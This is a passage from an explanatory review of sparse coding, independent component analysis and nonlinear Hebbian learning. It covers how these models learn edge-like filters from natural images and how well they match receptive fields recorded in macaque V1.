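Photographs were a harder case, and earlier networks based on principal components had failed to produce units like V1 cells from them. Olshausen and Field illustrated the failure by applying Sanger's rule to patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The resulting patterns extended over the whole patch, and most resembled no known cortical receptive field. The first few looked oriented, but only because they combined a few broad waves. Randomly shifting the waves that make up the images, without changing their strengths, destroys every edge, yet the resulting components looked identical.

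An image is a sum of waves with different frequencies, orientations and phases, where a wave's phase gives the position of its peaks. At an edge, waves of many frequencies line up. The correlations between pairs of pixels determine how strong each wave is, but not how the waves line up. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, point out that an image without its phase information looks like noise, while an image that keeps it is still recognizable when all its waves are made equally strong.

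Pairwise statistics also fail to capture orientation, since it takes at least three points to characterize a line. In their second paper, Olshausen and Field measured the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart in an image of squiggly lines. They then adjusted another image until its statistics matched, but the result contained no lines. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3 by 3 pixel blocks, short oriented lines appeared, even though these blocks covered a much smaller area.

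### The experiment on photographs

Olshausen and Field used ten 512-by-512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. In natural images, broad patterns of light and dark contain far more variance than fine detail, so without filtering, the squared error would have depended mostly on the broad patterns. They therefore first filtered the photographs to strengthen higher frequencies and remove the very highest, which contain artifacts of the pixel grid.

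The network had 192 units and received patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Olshausen and Field used the penalty log(1 + x²) and updated the basis functions after every 100 patches. Starting from random values, the basis functions became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

The great majority of them were then local, oriented and bandpass, meaning that each covered a limited range of spatial frequencies (the number of light and dark stripes in a given distance). They looked like short edges or bars at different places, angles and sizes, and together they covered the full range of all three. A few low-frequency functions extended over most of the patch. Two measurements allow a comparison with simple cells:

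| | Learned basis functions | Simple cells |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bandwidth, in octaves | 1.1 (standard deviation 0.5) | about 1.5 |
| Length divided by width | 1.3 (standard deviation 0.5) | about 2 |

An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency in a unit's range was on average about 2.1 times the lowest, compared with about 2.8 times for the cells. Olshausen and Field considered these values reasonably similar, but the learned patterns were stubbier than the cells' receptive fields.

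Learning also made the code sparser. The average entropy of a coefficient was 4.0 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for random basis functions under the same penalty. Excess kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. The mean squared error was 10 per cent of the image variance.

The coefficients were already sparse at the start, with a kurtosis of 7.0, even though the basis functions were random patterns. This is because the inner loop pushes activities toward zero whatever the basis functions are. Sparse activity in a trained network is therefore poor evidence that its units have found features. The further increase in kurtosis during learning, together with the form of the basis functions, is stronger evidence in this experiment.

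Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and making the code sparse are sufficient objectives to explain the main spatial properties of simple cells. They added that the result should not be surprising, because natural images contain local, oriented structures. In their second paper, they obtained similar basis functions using 144 units and 12-by-12-pixel patches.

### Basis functions and receptive fields

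The edges in this experiment are basis functions, whereas physiologists measure receptive fields. The two can differ even in a network of two units.

For example, we can measure the receptive fields of the units with basis functions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) by presenting one bright pixel at a time, again without a penalty. A spot on the first pixel produces the activities 1 and 0. A spot on the second pixel gives the units inputs of 0 and 0.6, and their activities settle at −1.33 and 1.67. The first unit thus has the receptive field (1, −1.33), though its basis function doesn't include the second pixel. The second unit has the receptive field (0, 1.67), so it responds only to the second pixel, though its basis function includes both.

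Olshausen and Field mapped the receptive fields of their trained units in the same way, using single-pixel spots filtered like the photographs. The receptive fields nearly matched the basis functions in form but were somewhat smaller. Olshausen and Field attributed the difference mainly to the penalty, which makes a unit more selective about what it responds to. In this network, either the receptive field or the basis function would therefore be a reasonable guide to what a unit detects, but overlap can make one of them misleading, as in the two-unit case.

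### More units than dimensions

The difference grows when the code is overcomplete, meaning that it has more units than the input has effective dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) is mainly about this case. In an overcomplete code, the basis functions must overlap, and at least one is a combination of others, so many different sets of coefficients reconstruct the same image. In *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski also used an assumed distribution of the coefficients to choose among these sets. They argued that overcomplete codes can approximate the statistics of the data more closely.

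For example, a network with an L1 penalty might have the basis functions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) for two-pixel images. It can represent the image (1, 1) with the coefficients (1, 1, 0), for a penalty of 2, or (0, 0, 1.41), for a penalty of 1.41, so it uses only the third, diagonal unit. For the image (1, 0), it uses only the first unit, for a penalty of 1, because combining the diagonal unit with a negative contribution from the second would give a penalty of 2.41.

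The first unit's response is now nonlinear. Its activity is 1 for the image (1, 0) and 0 for the image (0, 1), so if it were linear, its activity for their sum, (1, 1), would be 1. Its activity is instead 0, because the diagonal unit represents that image more sparsely. Olshausen and Field proposed that this effect, in which the code uses only the basis functions needed to represent an image, could explain the weak nonlinearities of simple cells.

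It also limits what an experimenter can learn from simple probes. Spots on single pixels would show that the first unit responds to the first pixel and not to the second, but not that activating both pixels silences the unit. No fixed pattern of weights can fully describe such a unit's response, although its basis function is still well defined.

### Bright bars, dark bars and non-negative codes

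The coefficients in these models can be negative. If a unit's basis function is a bright bar on a dark background, a coefficient of 1 adds that bar and a coefficient of −1 adds a dark bar on a bright background. The L1 penalty is the same for both, since it depends only on the coefficient's size. This is harmless for many purposes, but it means that each unit represents a line through the activity space with opposite features at its two ends. A cell's firing rate could not represent both features this way because it cannot be negative.

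Negative coefficients also let basis functions cancel each other. In Harpur's network with fixed weights, an input of line b alone matches none of the six patterns. If activities can be negative, the network describes this input perfectly as ab minus a, so the a unit responds strongly to an input that doesn't contain a. If activities can't be negative, the ab unit responds at half strength and some of the input remains unexplained.

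Hoyer's version of sparse coding requires the data, the basis functions and the coefficients to be non-negative. Each basis function has length 1, and the method minimizes half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients. For fixed basis functions, every local minimum of this objective is a global minimum, so the final value does not depend on the coefficients' starting values.

Hoyer tested this method on images of 3 by 3 pixels with ten known features. Six were single horizontal or vertical bars, and four were double bars made of two adjacent single bars. With ten units, the network learned all ten features. He compared it with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which also reconstructs the data without negative values but has no sparsity penalty. With six units, NMF found the six single bars. With ten, it missed some of them, and it did not find all ten features with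 any number of units.

Without a sparsity penalty, learning double bars would not improve the reconstruction, because two single bars already reconstruct each one perfectly. The penalty favors giving each double bar its own unit. In a basis function of length 1, each pixel is 0.58 for a single bar and 0.41 for a double bar. A double bar of strength 1 therefore adds 1 to the penalty if it has its own unit, but 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 if two single-bar units represent it. This is the same comparison as between (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707). The experiment is good evidence that the penalty can cause a detector to form, because the detectors for double bars disappeared when Hoyer removed the penalty.

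However, the same saving could produce a unit for something that is not a separate cause. If double bars were only chance combinations of two independent single bars, a dedicated unit would still reduce the penalty whenever the combination occurred. Harpur warned more generally that the sparsest code that preserves all the information uses a single active unit for every distinct input, like a winner-take-all group with an enormous number of units. The network therefore needs enough units to represent the features, but not so many that units begin to represent combinations. Harpur expected the range between these numbers to be wide enough in practice for an informed guess. He also suggested training successively larger networks until the sum of the units' entropies stops falling noticeably.

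In *Modeling Receptive Fields with Non-Negative Sparse Coding*, Hoyer applied the non-negative model to natural images. The argument for the model is partly physiological and partly that parts should add up to a whole without cancelling each other.

### Independent component analysis

Bell and Sejnowski also obtained edge detectors, but with a different method, independent component analysis (ICA). They modeled an image in the same way, as a sum of basis functions, x = As, where x contains the pixels, s contains the strengths of the underlying sources and the columns of A are the basis functions. They then looked for a matrix of filters W that would make the activities u = Wx statistically independent.

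The network has as many units as pixels, and each unit's activity uᵢ is a weighted sum of the input. To learn the weights, Bell and Sejnowski passed each activity through the S-shaped function yᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵢ)) and maximized the joint entropy of the yᵢ. The joint entropy is highest when each yᵢ takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often and the yᵢ are independent. If the S-shaped function matches the cumulative distribution of the sources, both conditions hold when each unit carries exactly one source.

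Learning stops when the average of (2yᵢ − 1)uⱼ is zero for every pair of different units, whereas an anti-Hebbian rule for linear units stops when the average of uᵢuⱼ is zero. Because yᵢ is a nonlinear function of uᵢ, the first condition also depends on higher-order statistics, including those that describe edges.

The training data were 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Bell and Sejnowski whitened the patches first, after which learning had little to do except find a rotation. With 144 units, whitening leaves 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 angles free. They compared the result with two other choices of these angles:

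| Filters | Form | Average excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Waves that cover the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Symmetrical whitening | One pixel minus its surroundings, the same at every position | 4.5 |
| Independent components | Mostly oriented and local | 10.04 |

The comparison is well controlled because all three sets of filters have the same input and produce uncorrelated activities. Only the ICA filters include edge detectors, so decorrelation cannot explain them, and the additional requirement of independence made the difference. Pairs of ICA filter activities also had the joint distribution closest to what independence predicts. Learning gave similar filters when it started from random weights or used unwhitened data, though it was much slower with unwhitened data.

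One unit responded to the average brightness of the patch rather than to edges, and some of the finest filters were small checkerboards. Most of the other filters were thin and preferred high spatial frequencies, whereas the preferences of cells in V1 span several octaves. Bell and Sejnowski explained that small filters cover less of the patch, so the network needs more of them. They acknowledged that the result partly supported Roland Baddeley's objection that maximizing kurtosis would produce filters only two pixels wide.

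Image preprocessing also accounted for part of the apparent difference between ICA and Olshausen and Field's sparse coding. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on the original photographs, the filters were local, but the corresponding basis functions were not and looked like long edges crossing the patch. When they ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, the basis functions became local and varied in size, much like Olshausen and Field's.

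### The penalty inside ICA

ICA produces edge detectors without an explicit penalty on activity or inhibition between units while it processes an image, but its S-shaped function favors sparse activity much as a penalty would. *Learning linear, sparse, factorial codes* (Olshausen, 1996) showed that sparse coding is formally related to Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm when we treat both as maximum-likelihood estimation.

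In these terms, ICA minimizes the average over images of

Σᵢ [|uᵢ| + 2 log(1 + e^(−|uᵢ|))] − log |det W|

The expression in square brackets is nearly equal to |uᵢ| when an activity is large, so it behaves like an L1 penalty that is rounded near zero. For example, the penalty is 6.40 for the activities (5, 0) and 7.19 for the rotated activities (3.54, 3.54). The last term measures how much W expands or shrinks volumes in the input space. It keeps the network from reducing the penalty by making all its weights small, which Olshausen and Field prevented by controlling the variance.

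Because W is the inverse of A, each ICA filter subtracts the input that belongs to other units' basis functions. With the basis functions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the inverse has the rows (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67), the same receptive fields that the inner loop produced without the penalty. Lateral inhibition computes this subtraction afresh for every image, while ICA stores it in the weights. Fixed filters are sufficient only when there are as many units as dimensions and the activities must reconstruct the image exactly. Sparse coding can use an overcomplete set of basis functions and leave out weak components of an image, but it has to settle the activities for each image.

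ICA in this form also assumes that all sources have heavy tails. Bell and Sejnowski note that a version without this assumption would find a few components of natural images with low kurtosis, though most would still have heavy tails.

### What independence determines

ICA theory gives the clearest conditions under which single units must correspond to true features. Suppose the data are a linear mixture of independent sources, with as many sources as inputs and no two sources contributing in the same proportions to every input. If at most one source is Gaussian, requiring the units' activities to be independent determines the sources except for their order, sign and scale. Pierre Comon set out the exact conditions in 1994.

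Those three exceptions are unavoidable because if s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are −2s₂ and s₁, and the basis functions can change to compensate. None of these changes mixes two sources in one unit, so a unit that carries −2s₂ still detects only the second source. A ReLU layer allows the same changes, except for the change of sign.

This result is stronger than a privileged basis, because in the best solution each true source lies along a unit's axis and each unit carries only one source. An algorithm may not reach that solution. Bell and Sejnowski caution that an independent solution may not exist for a given dataset. Even if it does, their algorithm may not find it, because the S-shaped function only approximates the true distribution of the sources.

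Photographs satisfy the conditions at best approximately. A nearby object hides what is behind it instead of adding to it, and Harpur calls the linear model "a very large assumption" because few real features combine by addition. The theorem therefore justifies confidence in single units when the data are a sum of independent sources, as in the artificial datasets. For photographs, it does not establish that each edge detector corresponds to a separate cause in the scene. For example, a long contour has one cause but activates many edge detectors along its length.

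## Whether the sparsity penalty or the images produce the filters

Sparse coding and ICA both learned edge detectors from photographs, even though ICA has no inhibition between units while it processes an image. This casts doubt on the second premise of the inference, that competition caused the detectors. Photographs may instead contain so many edges that most learning methods would find them. Or each unit's own learning rule could be enough to produce a detector, whatever the other units do. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing the learning rule, the images or the number of units while keeping the rest the same.

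### One learning rule behind many models

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, argued that most of these models share one form of learning. A unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a drive, u. Its activity is some function of the drive, y = g(u), and its weights change in proportion to the input times some function of the activity, h(y). Together these give

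Δw ∝ x f(u), where f(u) = h(g(u))

They call this nonlinear Hebbian learning. After each step, the unit rescales its weights to a fixed length. The unit's response and its learning rule affect what it learns only through their combined function f, so a nonlinear response with a plain Hebbian rule can have the same result as a linear response with a nonlinear rule.

In sparse coding, the nonlinearity is in the unit's response. In a network with a single unit, an L1 penalty of strength λ and no negative activities, the activity that minimizes the objective is u − λ if the drive u exceeds λ, and zero otherwise, so the penalty acts as a threshold. The basis function then changes by a plain Hebbian rule, apart from a term that affects only its length. ICA has linear activities and a nonlinear learning rule. The 1982 model by Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro (BCM) has both kinds of nonlinearity, as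 does a model of spiking neurons that Brito and Gerstner fitted to measurements from the cortex.

The reduction is less exact for networks of many units. In sparse coding, each unit learns from the part of the input that the other units leave unexplained. Brito and Gerstner dropped this term from the learning rule and replaced inhibition based on the overlap between filters with inhibition through anti-Hebbian connections. They had no theoretical justification for dropping the term, but the filters in their simulations looked much the same without it.

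### Why a single unit can find a feature

Nonlinear Hebbian learning increases the average of F(u), where u is the drive and F is the integral of f. If the input is white and the weights have a fixed length, the drive has the same variance in every direction. One direction can then give a higher average F(u) than another only if the drive's distribution differs between them.

For the rule f(u) = u³, F(u) = u⁴/4. On white input, the average of F is highest when the drive's excess kurtosis is highest. If the unit receives two independent Laplace sources, the kurtosis is highest when the drive carries only one of them, so learning turns the weights toward one source. The unit becomes a detector for that source without competing with any other unit.

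The threshold in sparse coding has a similar effect. We can compare a Laplace source with a Gaussian one, both with variance 1, by averaging the squared amount by which each exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the average is 0.5 for both, so the rule favors neither source. With a threshold of 1, it is 0.12 for the Laplace source and 0.075 for the Gaussian, and with a threshold of 3 it is about 35 times as large for the Laplace source. The penalty therefore affects even a single unit, by making its response nonlinear rather than by making it compete with other units.

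### Ten functions on the same photographs

To test whether real images behave like this, Brito and Gerstner used a million whitened patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They first compared five candidate filters: random weights, two wave patterns that covered the patch, a bright center with a dark surround, and a small oriented edge. For each filter, they calculated the average of F with five versions of f: three from sparse coding with different penalties, one from ICA and one from the models of cortical neurons. The small oriented edge had the highest average with all five versions.

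They then trained single units from random starting weights, with four runs for each of ten functions. Seven of the functions, the original five plus u³ and −sin(u), produced localized, oriented filters. When they reversed the sign of any of the seven, the unit learned a pattern that looked random, because the rule then drove the weights toward the direction with the lightest tails. A linear function produced no selectivity. Two symmetric functions, which give the same value for u and −u, produced filters that were localized but had no orientation.

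The result is robust, but it does not hold for every nonlinear rule. Roughly half of the possible functions should work. For instance, Brito and Gerstner show that a unit can raise its positive drive to any power greater than 1. The images determine what a unit learns under the rules that work. From whitened photographs, a single unit generally learns either a small edge or a random pattern.

The similarity of the results also weakens an argument for sparse coding as a model of images. Penalties that assume different distributions for an image's causes lead to nearly the same filters, so getting edge filters from one penalty does not show that its assumption is right.

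If the images determine the filters, changing the images should change what the units learn. Saxe, Bhand and colleagues, in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, tested this by simulating an experiment in which kittens wore goggles that severely restricted the orientations they could see. They removed all but one orientation from some of their training images, and trained ICA, sparse coding, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and a restricted Boltzmann machine (a probabilistic network with on/off hidden units). In all five, a disproportionate number of units came to prefer the remaining orientation. But all five methods produce sparse codes, so this comparison cannot show that sparsity is unnecessary. Brito and Gerstner's single units are better evidence on that point, because nothing limited how often they were active.

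### What the other units change

When Brito and Gerstner trained 50 units separately, most of the filters were horizontal or vertical edges at random positions. They then trained 50 units together, with inhibitory connections that grew stronger between units whose activities were correlated. These filters were spread more evenly over the patch, except near its borders, and some were diagonal. In a network of 1,000 units, the filters covered many combinations of position, orientation and length.

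Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012), in *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, found a more extreme version of this contrast. They trained 256 BCM units on patches of photographs filtered roughly as the retina would filter them. Without connections between the units, most learned long, nearly identical vertical filters, so the population represented a few prominent features many times and missed much of the rest.

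They then added a form of competition found in V1, in which a unit's activity falls as the total activity around it rises. If cⱼ is a unit's activity before competition, its activity afterwards is

β cⱼ / (α + Σᵢ cᵢ²)

where the sum covers all 256 units. With α = 1 and β = 2, the units learned filters with a much wider range of orientations. But the constants had to be of similar size. When α was much larger than β, the filters were broad and had no orientation, and when it was much smaller, they looked like noise. Adding competition can therefore remove selectivity that units would develop on their own.

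Competition can also affect selectivity if the images are not fully white. The filter that Olshausen and Field applied to their photographs in 1996 left more variance in broad patterns than in fine ones. Brito and Gerstner prepared images in the same way. When they trained a network of four units, its filters covered most of the patch, much like principal components. In networks of 50 and 1,000 units, inhibition pushed units away from patterns that others already represented, and more localized filters appeared. Competition may therefore partly explain why the 1996 experiment produced small edges, although it isn't needed when the images are white.

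### K-means on image patches

Whitening has an equally large effect on k-means, the clustering method that resembles Rumelhart and Zipser's competitive learning. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, ran k-means on patches from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. On whitened patches, the cluster centers were sharply localized edges, very similar to the filters that a sparse autoencoder and a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine learned. Without whitening, the centers looked different. The competition was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

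K-means assigns each patch to one center rather than describing it as a sum of parts, but it can still find the parts if few are present at once. If two white sources are rarely active together, most of the large inputs lie close to the direction of one source or the other, and cluster centers tend to settle there. Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse*, analyzed this connection mathematically and found that whitening was important. The success of k-means shows that a network can learn edges without the reconstruction model that sparse coding uses, but it doesn't show that competition is unnecessary, because k-means is itself winner-take-all.

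Coates and colleagues also varied the competition after training. In their "hard" code, only the unit with the nearest center was active. In their "triangle" code, a unit's activity was the average distance from the patch to all the centers minus the distance to its own center, or zero if the result was negative. If the distances to three centers are 2, 3 and 7, the average is 4 and the activities are 2, 1 and 0. About half of the units are active in this code. They then trained a linear classifier on the activities of 1,600 units, using CIFAR-10 and NORB, another set of labeled images:

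| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on NORB |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, hard | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| Sparse restricted Boltzmann machine | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| K-means, triangle | 77.9% | 97.0% |

On CIFAR-10, k-means had the lowest accuracy when the units competed most strictly after learning and the highest when they competed less strictly, with nothing else changed. Accuracy does not measure whether each unit detects one feature, but the comparison separates competition that shapes the weights from competition that limits how many units respond to an input. The older networks combined the two.

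### Making groups sparse instead of units

Another kind of experiment keeps the images and the sparsity but changes what has to be sparse. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) used independent subspace analysis, which divides the units into groups and looks for filters that make the groups' total activities as independent as possible. A group's total activity is the square root of the sum of its units' squared activities. For photographs, this amounts to applying a sparsity penalty to the groups.

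With two groups of two units, the group penalty compares with the ordinary L1 penalty as follows:

| First group | Second group | L1 penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| (0.71, 0) | (0.71, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Unlike the L1 penalty, the group penalty rises only when activity is spread across different groups, so rotating the activities within a group does not change the penalty. The group penalty therefore privileges the division into groups but not the individual unit axes within each group.

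In *Emergence of Topography and Complex Cell Properties from Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer trained 40 groups of four units on patches of wildlife photographs. The basis functions within a group had nearly the same orientation and frequency and lay close together, but their phases differed. As a result, the length of a group's activity vector depended on a pattern's orientation and frequency but hardly at all on its phase. It also changed little when the pattern moved slightly. Complex cells in V1 have both properties.

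Two units together can represent a grating's strength independently of its phase. Suppose one responds best to a bright bar and the other to an edge at the same place and angle. A grating of strength A and phase φ then produces the activities A cos φ and A sin φ. Each activity changes with phase, but the square root of the sum of their squares is always A.

This is the clearest evidence that the quantity a network makes sparse determines what aligns with a feature. Single units carried the features when the penalty applied to single activities, but when it applied to groups, each group carried an orientation and its units divided up the phases arbitrarily. However, the designers chose the group size, and the method can find such groups only if the images contain suitable patterns.

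The experiment also shows that judging units by their appearance can mislead. Each unit in a group still looked like an edge or bar detector, because mixing filters with the same orientation and frequency gives another filter of the same kind with a different phase. Someone examining the units one at a time could easily conclude that each represented its own feature, although any other axes within the group would have given the same penalty.

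Hyvärinen and Hoyer also tried overlapping groups, each a 3 by 3 neighborhood on a grid. The units formed an ordered map, as in Kohonen's networks, but neighboring units were less redundant. Neighbors tended to be active at the same time, yet their activities were uncorrelated because their phases differed.

### How much the edge filters gain

Edges are the best axes that ICA can find for removing redundancy from photographs, but they are only slightly better than others. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, compared ICA with several methods that only decorrelate, using patches from 2 by 2 to 16 by 16 pixels. All the methods came within 5 per cent of each other, and the extra gain from ICA was always less than 2 per cent.

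Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, repeated the comparison with an improved version of ICA. Their baseline was random whitening, which makes the activities white and then applies a random rotation. For patches of 7 by 7 pixels, this baseline removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per dimension from gray images and 4.07 bits from color images. Better choices of the rotation removed only a little more:

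| Filters | Extra bits removed, gray | Extra bits removed, color |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical whitening | 0.026 (0.8%) | 0.059 (1.4%) |
| Principal components | 0.035 (1.1%) | 0.063 (1.5%) |
| Independent components | 0.077 (2.4%) | 0.135 (3.2%) |

ICA's advantage was about as small for larger patches. Earlier work on the same color images had reported a gain of more than 100 per cent. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce that gain, and they could not find out why because it was unclear how the earlier researchers had made their estimates.

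They then fitted a model that uses only the length of the whitened patch vector, which is roughly the patch's overall contrast. Rotating the filters doesn't change this model, so their shape has no role in it. Although it has two adjustable parameters and the ICA model for color patches has more than 10,000, it described new patches better than ICA did. Compared with random whitening, it used 0.287 fewer bits per dimension on gray images, against 0.088 fewer for ICA, and 0.276 fewer on color images, against 0.164. Much of the dependence left after whitening therefore comes from contrast, which raises or lowers many activities together, and no choice of axes can remove it.

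A further test confirmed that the ICA activities are not independent. Eichhorn and colleagues shuffled each unit's activities across patches, which removes any dependence between units, and then rotated the result back to the random axes. The distributions along those axes became almost Gaussian, whereas for real patches they have heavy tails. If the activities had been independent, shuffling would not have changed these distributions.

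ICA did worse still at reconstructing images from activities rounded to limited precision. For the same squared error, principal components needed up to 1 bit per dimension less. To test whether the few bits that ICA gains are especially important to human vision, Eichhorn and colleagues generated patches from the ICA model, but these looked no more natural than patches from random whitening. Their measurements cover only linear filters with no more units than dimensions, so an overcomplete sparse code might gain more.

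Brito and Gerstner's simulations show that a small advantage is enough for a learning rule to find edges when nothing opposes it. But such an advantage does little to keep a network's features on those axes if another part of its training favors different ones.

### What competition still explains

Even if each unit can find a feature on its own, a layer of units that don't interact will usually miss many features. If the data contain ten equally prominent sources and each of ten units learns one at random, the chance that they find all ten is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800. Some interaction has to stop units from learning the same feature, though it need not be inhibition. The term −log |det W| does this in ICA, because it becomes infinite if two units have the same filter.

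The second premise therefore holds better for some networks than for others. Rumelhart and Zipser's letter detectors and Földiák's bar detectors needed competition. In sparse coding of whitened photographs, the units would become edge detectors even without competition, and competition makes them detect different edges from one another.

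## How well sparse coding fits recorded neurons in V1

Sparse coding owes much of its reputation to the resemblance between its filters and the simple cells of V1. The 1996 experiment supported that resemblance with two averages, one for bandwidth and one for length. A stricter test compares the shapes of many individual cells with those of the model's units, and checks whether the cells' activity is sparse in the way the model requires.

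### The shapes of simple cells

Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, recorded from simple cells in anesthetized macaques while showing the animals a sequence of gratings with varied orientations, frequencies and phases. He reconstructed each cell's receptive field from the correlations between the gratings and the cell's firing. The method works only if the eye stays still, because for a typical cell, a movement of a thirtieth of a degree shifts the grating by 48 degrees of phase. Ringach discarded 37 of his 107 recordings because the eye might have moved, which left 70 cells.

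A Gabor function described most of these receptive fields well. Ringach measured the standard deviation of the function's bell-shaped envelope across and along the stripes, in units of one light-dark cycle. Receptive fields of the same shape therefore have the same pair of values, whatever their size, position or orientation.

The value across the stripes, n, determines how many stripes are visible. If the central stripe is at the peak of the envelope, the field's strength half a cycle away is exp(−1/(8n²)) of its strength at the center. This is 4 per cent when n = 0.2, so the field looks like a single blob, and 61 per cent when n = 0.5, where the field has several clear stripes.

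The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve that ran from round blobs to fields with several long stripes. Ringach then plotted ICA filters and the receptive fields of sparse-coding units in the same way. The ICA filters clustered around one point, so they had nearly the same shape at different sizes and angles. The sparse-coding units varied more, but the vast majority had more stripes than the cells. Neither model produced many of the blob-like, broadly tuned fields that are common in V1.

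The models fit the recorded cells better on symmetry. The cells fell into two groups, one symmetrical like a bar and the other antisymmetrical like an edge, with light on one side and dark on the other. Sharply tuned cells tended to be edge-like, and so did the sparse-coding units.

Ringach thought it premature to reject the principle behind either model, because the filters depend on the preprocessing, the choice of photographs and the algorithm, and nobody had explored these effects thoroughly. But his data show that "V1-like" had been a loose description, since the early models reproduced one kind of simple cell and missed much of the variety.

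### Counting active units

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, suspected that the penalty was at fault. Olshausen and Field's penalty grows smoothly with each activity, so it favors weak activity without requiring many units to be exactly silent. Rehn and Sommer replaced it with a fixed cost θ for every active unit, however active it is:

E = ½ (squared reconstruction error) + θ × (number of active units)

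If basis functions have length 1, a unit with activity a can reduce the first term by at most a²/2. The unit is worth using only if a²/2 exceeds θ, so activities between zero and √(2θ) should not occur. For patches of 16 by 16 pixels, θ was 0.31, so this gap should extend to 0.79. A lone unit with a drive of 0.5 stays silent, while one with a drive of 2 has an activity of 2. An L1 penalty of the same size would give these two units activities of 0.19 and 1.69. The histogram of activities in the trained network had a gap of about the predicted width.

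Finding the best set of active units is a combinatorial problem with no known fast solution, so their network finds an approximate one. As in ordinary sparse coding, units inhibit one another according to the overlap between their basis functions, but a threshold then determines whether each unit is active.

Rehn and Sommer trained both kinds of network on whitened photographs, with three times as many units as pixels. In one demonstration, the new network reconstructed an image well from patches of 8 by 8 pixels, using an average of 4.8 of its 192 units per patch. As a control, they took the codes from the original network, removed the weak activities and readjusted the rest. The control reconstructed the images less accurately than the new network at every level of sparseness they tested, so keeping the most active units of a smoothly penalized code does not give the best small set.

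The new network's receptive fields included blobs, edges and fields with many stripes, and their distribution closely matched recordings from 146 macaque cells. The original network again produced a narrower range of edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer attributed the difference to the number of active units. When very few units can respond to each patch, each unit learns from a small and closely matched selection of patches.

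The match comes partly from tuning θ. The researchers tried values across several orders of magnitude and kept the one that brought each model closest to the monkey data. They tuned the original network in the same way and it still didn't match the data, so the comparison between the two models is more convincing than the agreement with V1 alone.

Counting active units may not be necessary. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) note in *A sparse coding model with synaptically local plasticity and spiking neurons* that networks with an L1 penalty and four times as many units as pixels had learned a similar variety of shapes, although nobody had compared these with V1 quantitatively. Cortex is far more overcomplete than any of these models. Rehn and Sommer cite an estimate that about 100,000 V1 neurons analyze the signals from 196 input fibers, or roughly 500 per fiber.

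### A network with spikes and local learning

These models also learn in a way that would be difficult for the brain, because each sparse-coding unit learns from the residual left by the whole network. Each connection would therefore need information about the activities and weights of every other unit. Zylberberg and colleagues instead used Oja's rule, in which a unit subtracts only its own contribution and needs only information available at the connection. The two rules are identical when only one unit is active and differ for images that activate several, but they showed that the rules approximately agree on average when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. Sparseness and decorrelation therefore make local learning possible here, as well as shaping the code.

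The rest of the network follows Földiák's design, with anti-Hebbian inhibition and adjustable thresholds. Its units accumulate input, gradually lose it, and fire a spike when the accumulated input reaches a threshold. A unit's activity is the number of spikes it fires for an image. Zylberberg and colleagues trained 1,536 units on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, with a target average of 0.05 spikes per unit per image, or about 77 spikes per image across the network. Because a unit cannot fire a fraction of a spike, a low average means most units must be silent.

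The units developed small blobs, oriented Gabor-like fields and long edge detectors, the same variety as in the macaque recordings. This comparison, like Rehn and Sommer's, used fitted Gabor functions and left out fields that a Gabor function could not sensibly describe.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, later compared model and macaque receptive fields without using Gabor functions. They shifted, rotated and resized each receptive field from a smaller network to match each of 250 macaque fields, and recorded how much of the variation between pixels the best match explained. To allow for noise, they also matched each macaque field with the other 249. The network's fields matched the macaque fields almost as well as other macaque fields did, though the small difference was statistically significant.

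A sparse code accounts reasonably well for the shapes of simple cells' receptive fields. However, ICA and single units with nonlinear Hebbian rules also learn oriented filters, so the existence of edge-like cells is weak evidence that V1 uses a sparse code. The blob-like receptive fields and the mixture of shapes are more informative, because the early models failed to produce them.

### Sparser responses to larger scenes

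Recordings of activity test the theory more directly if they measure the right kind of sparseness. Willmore and Tolhurst compared image codes and showed that a code can rank high on lifetime sparseness and low on population sparseness. Recording one cell at a time can measure only lifetime sparseness.

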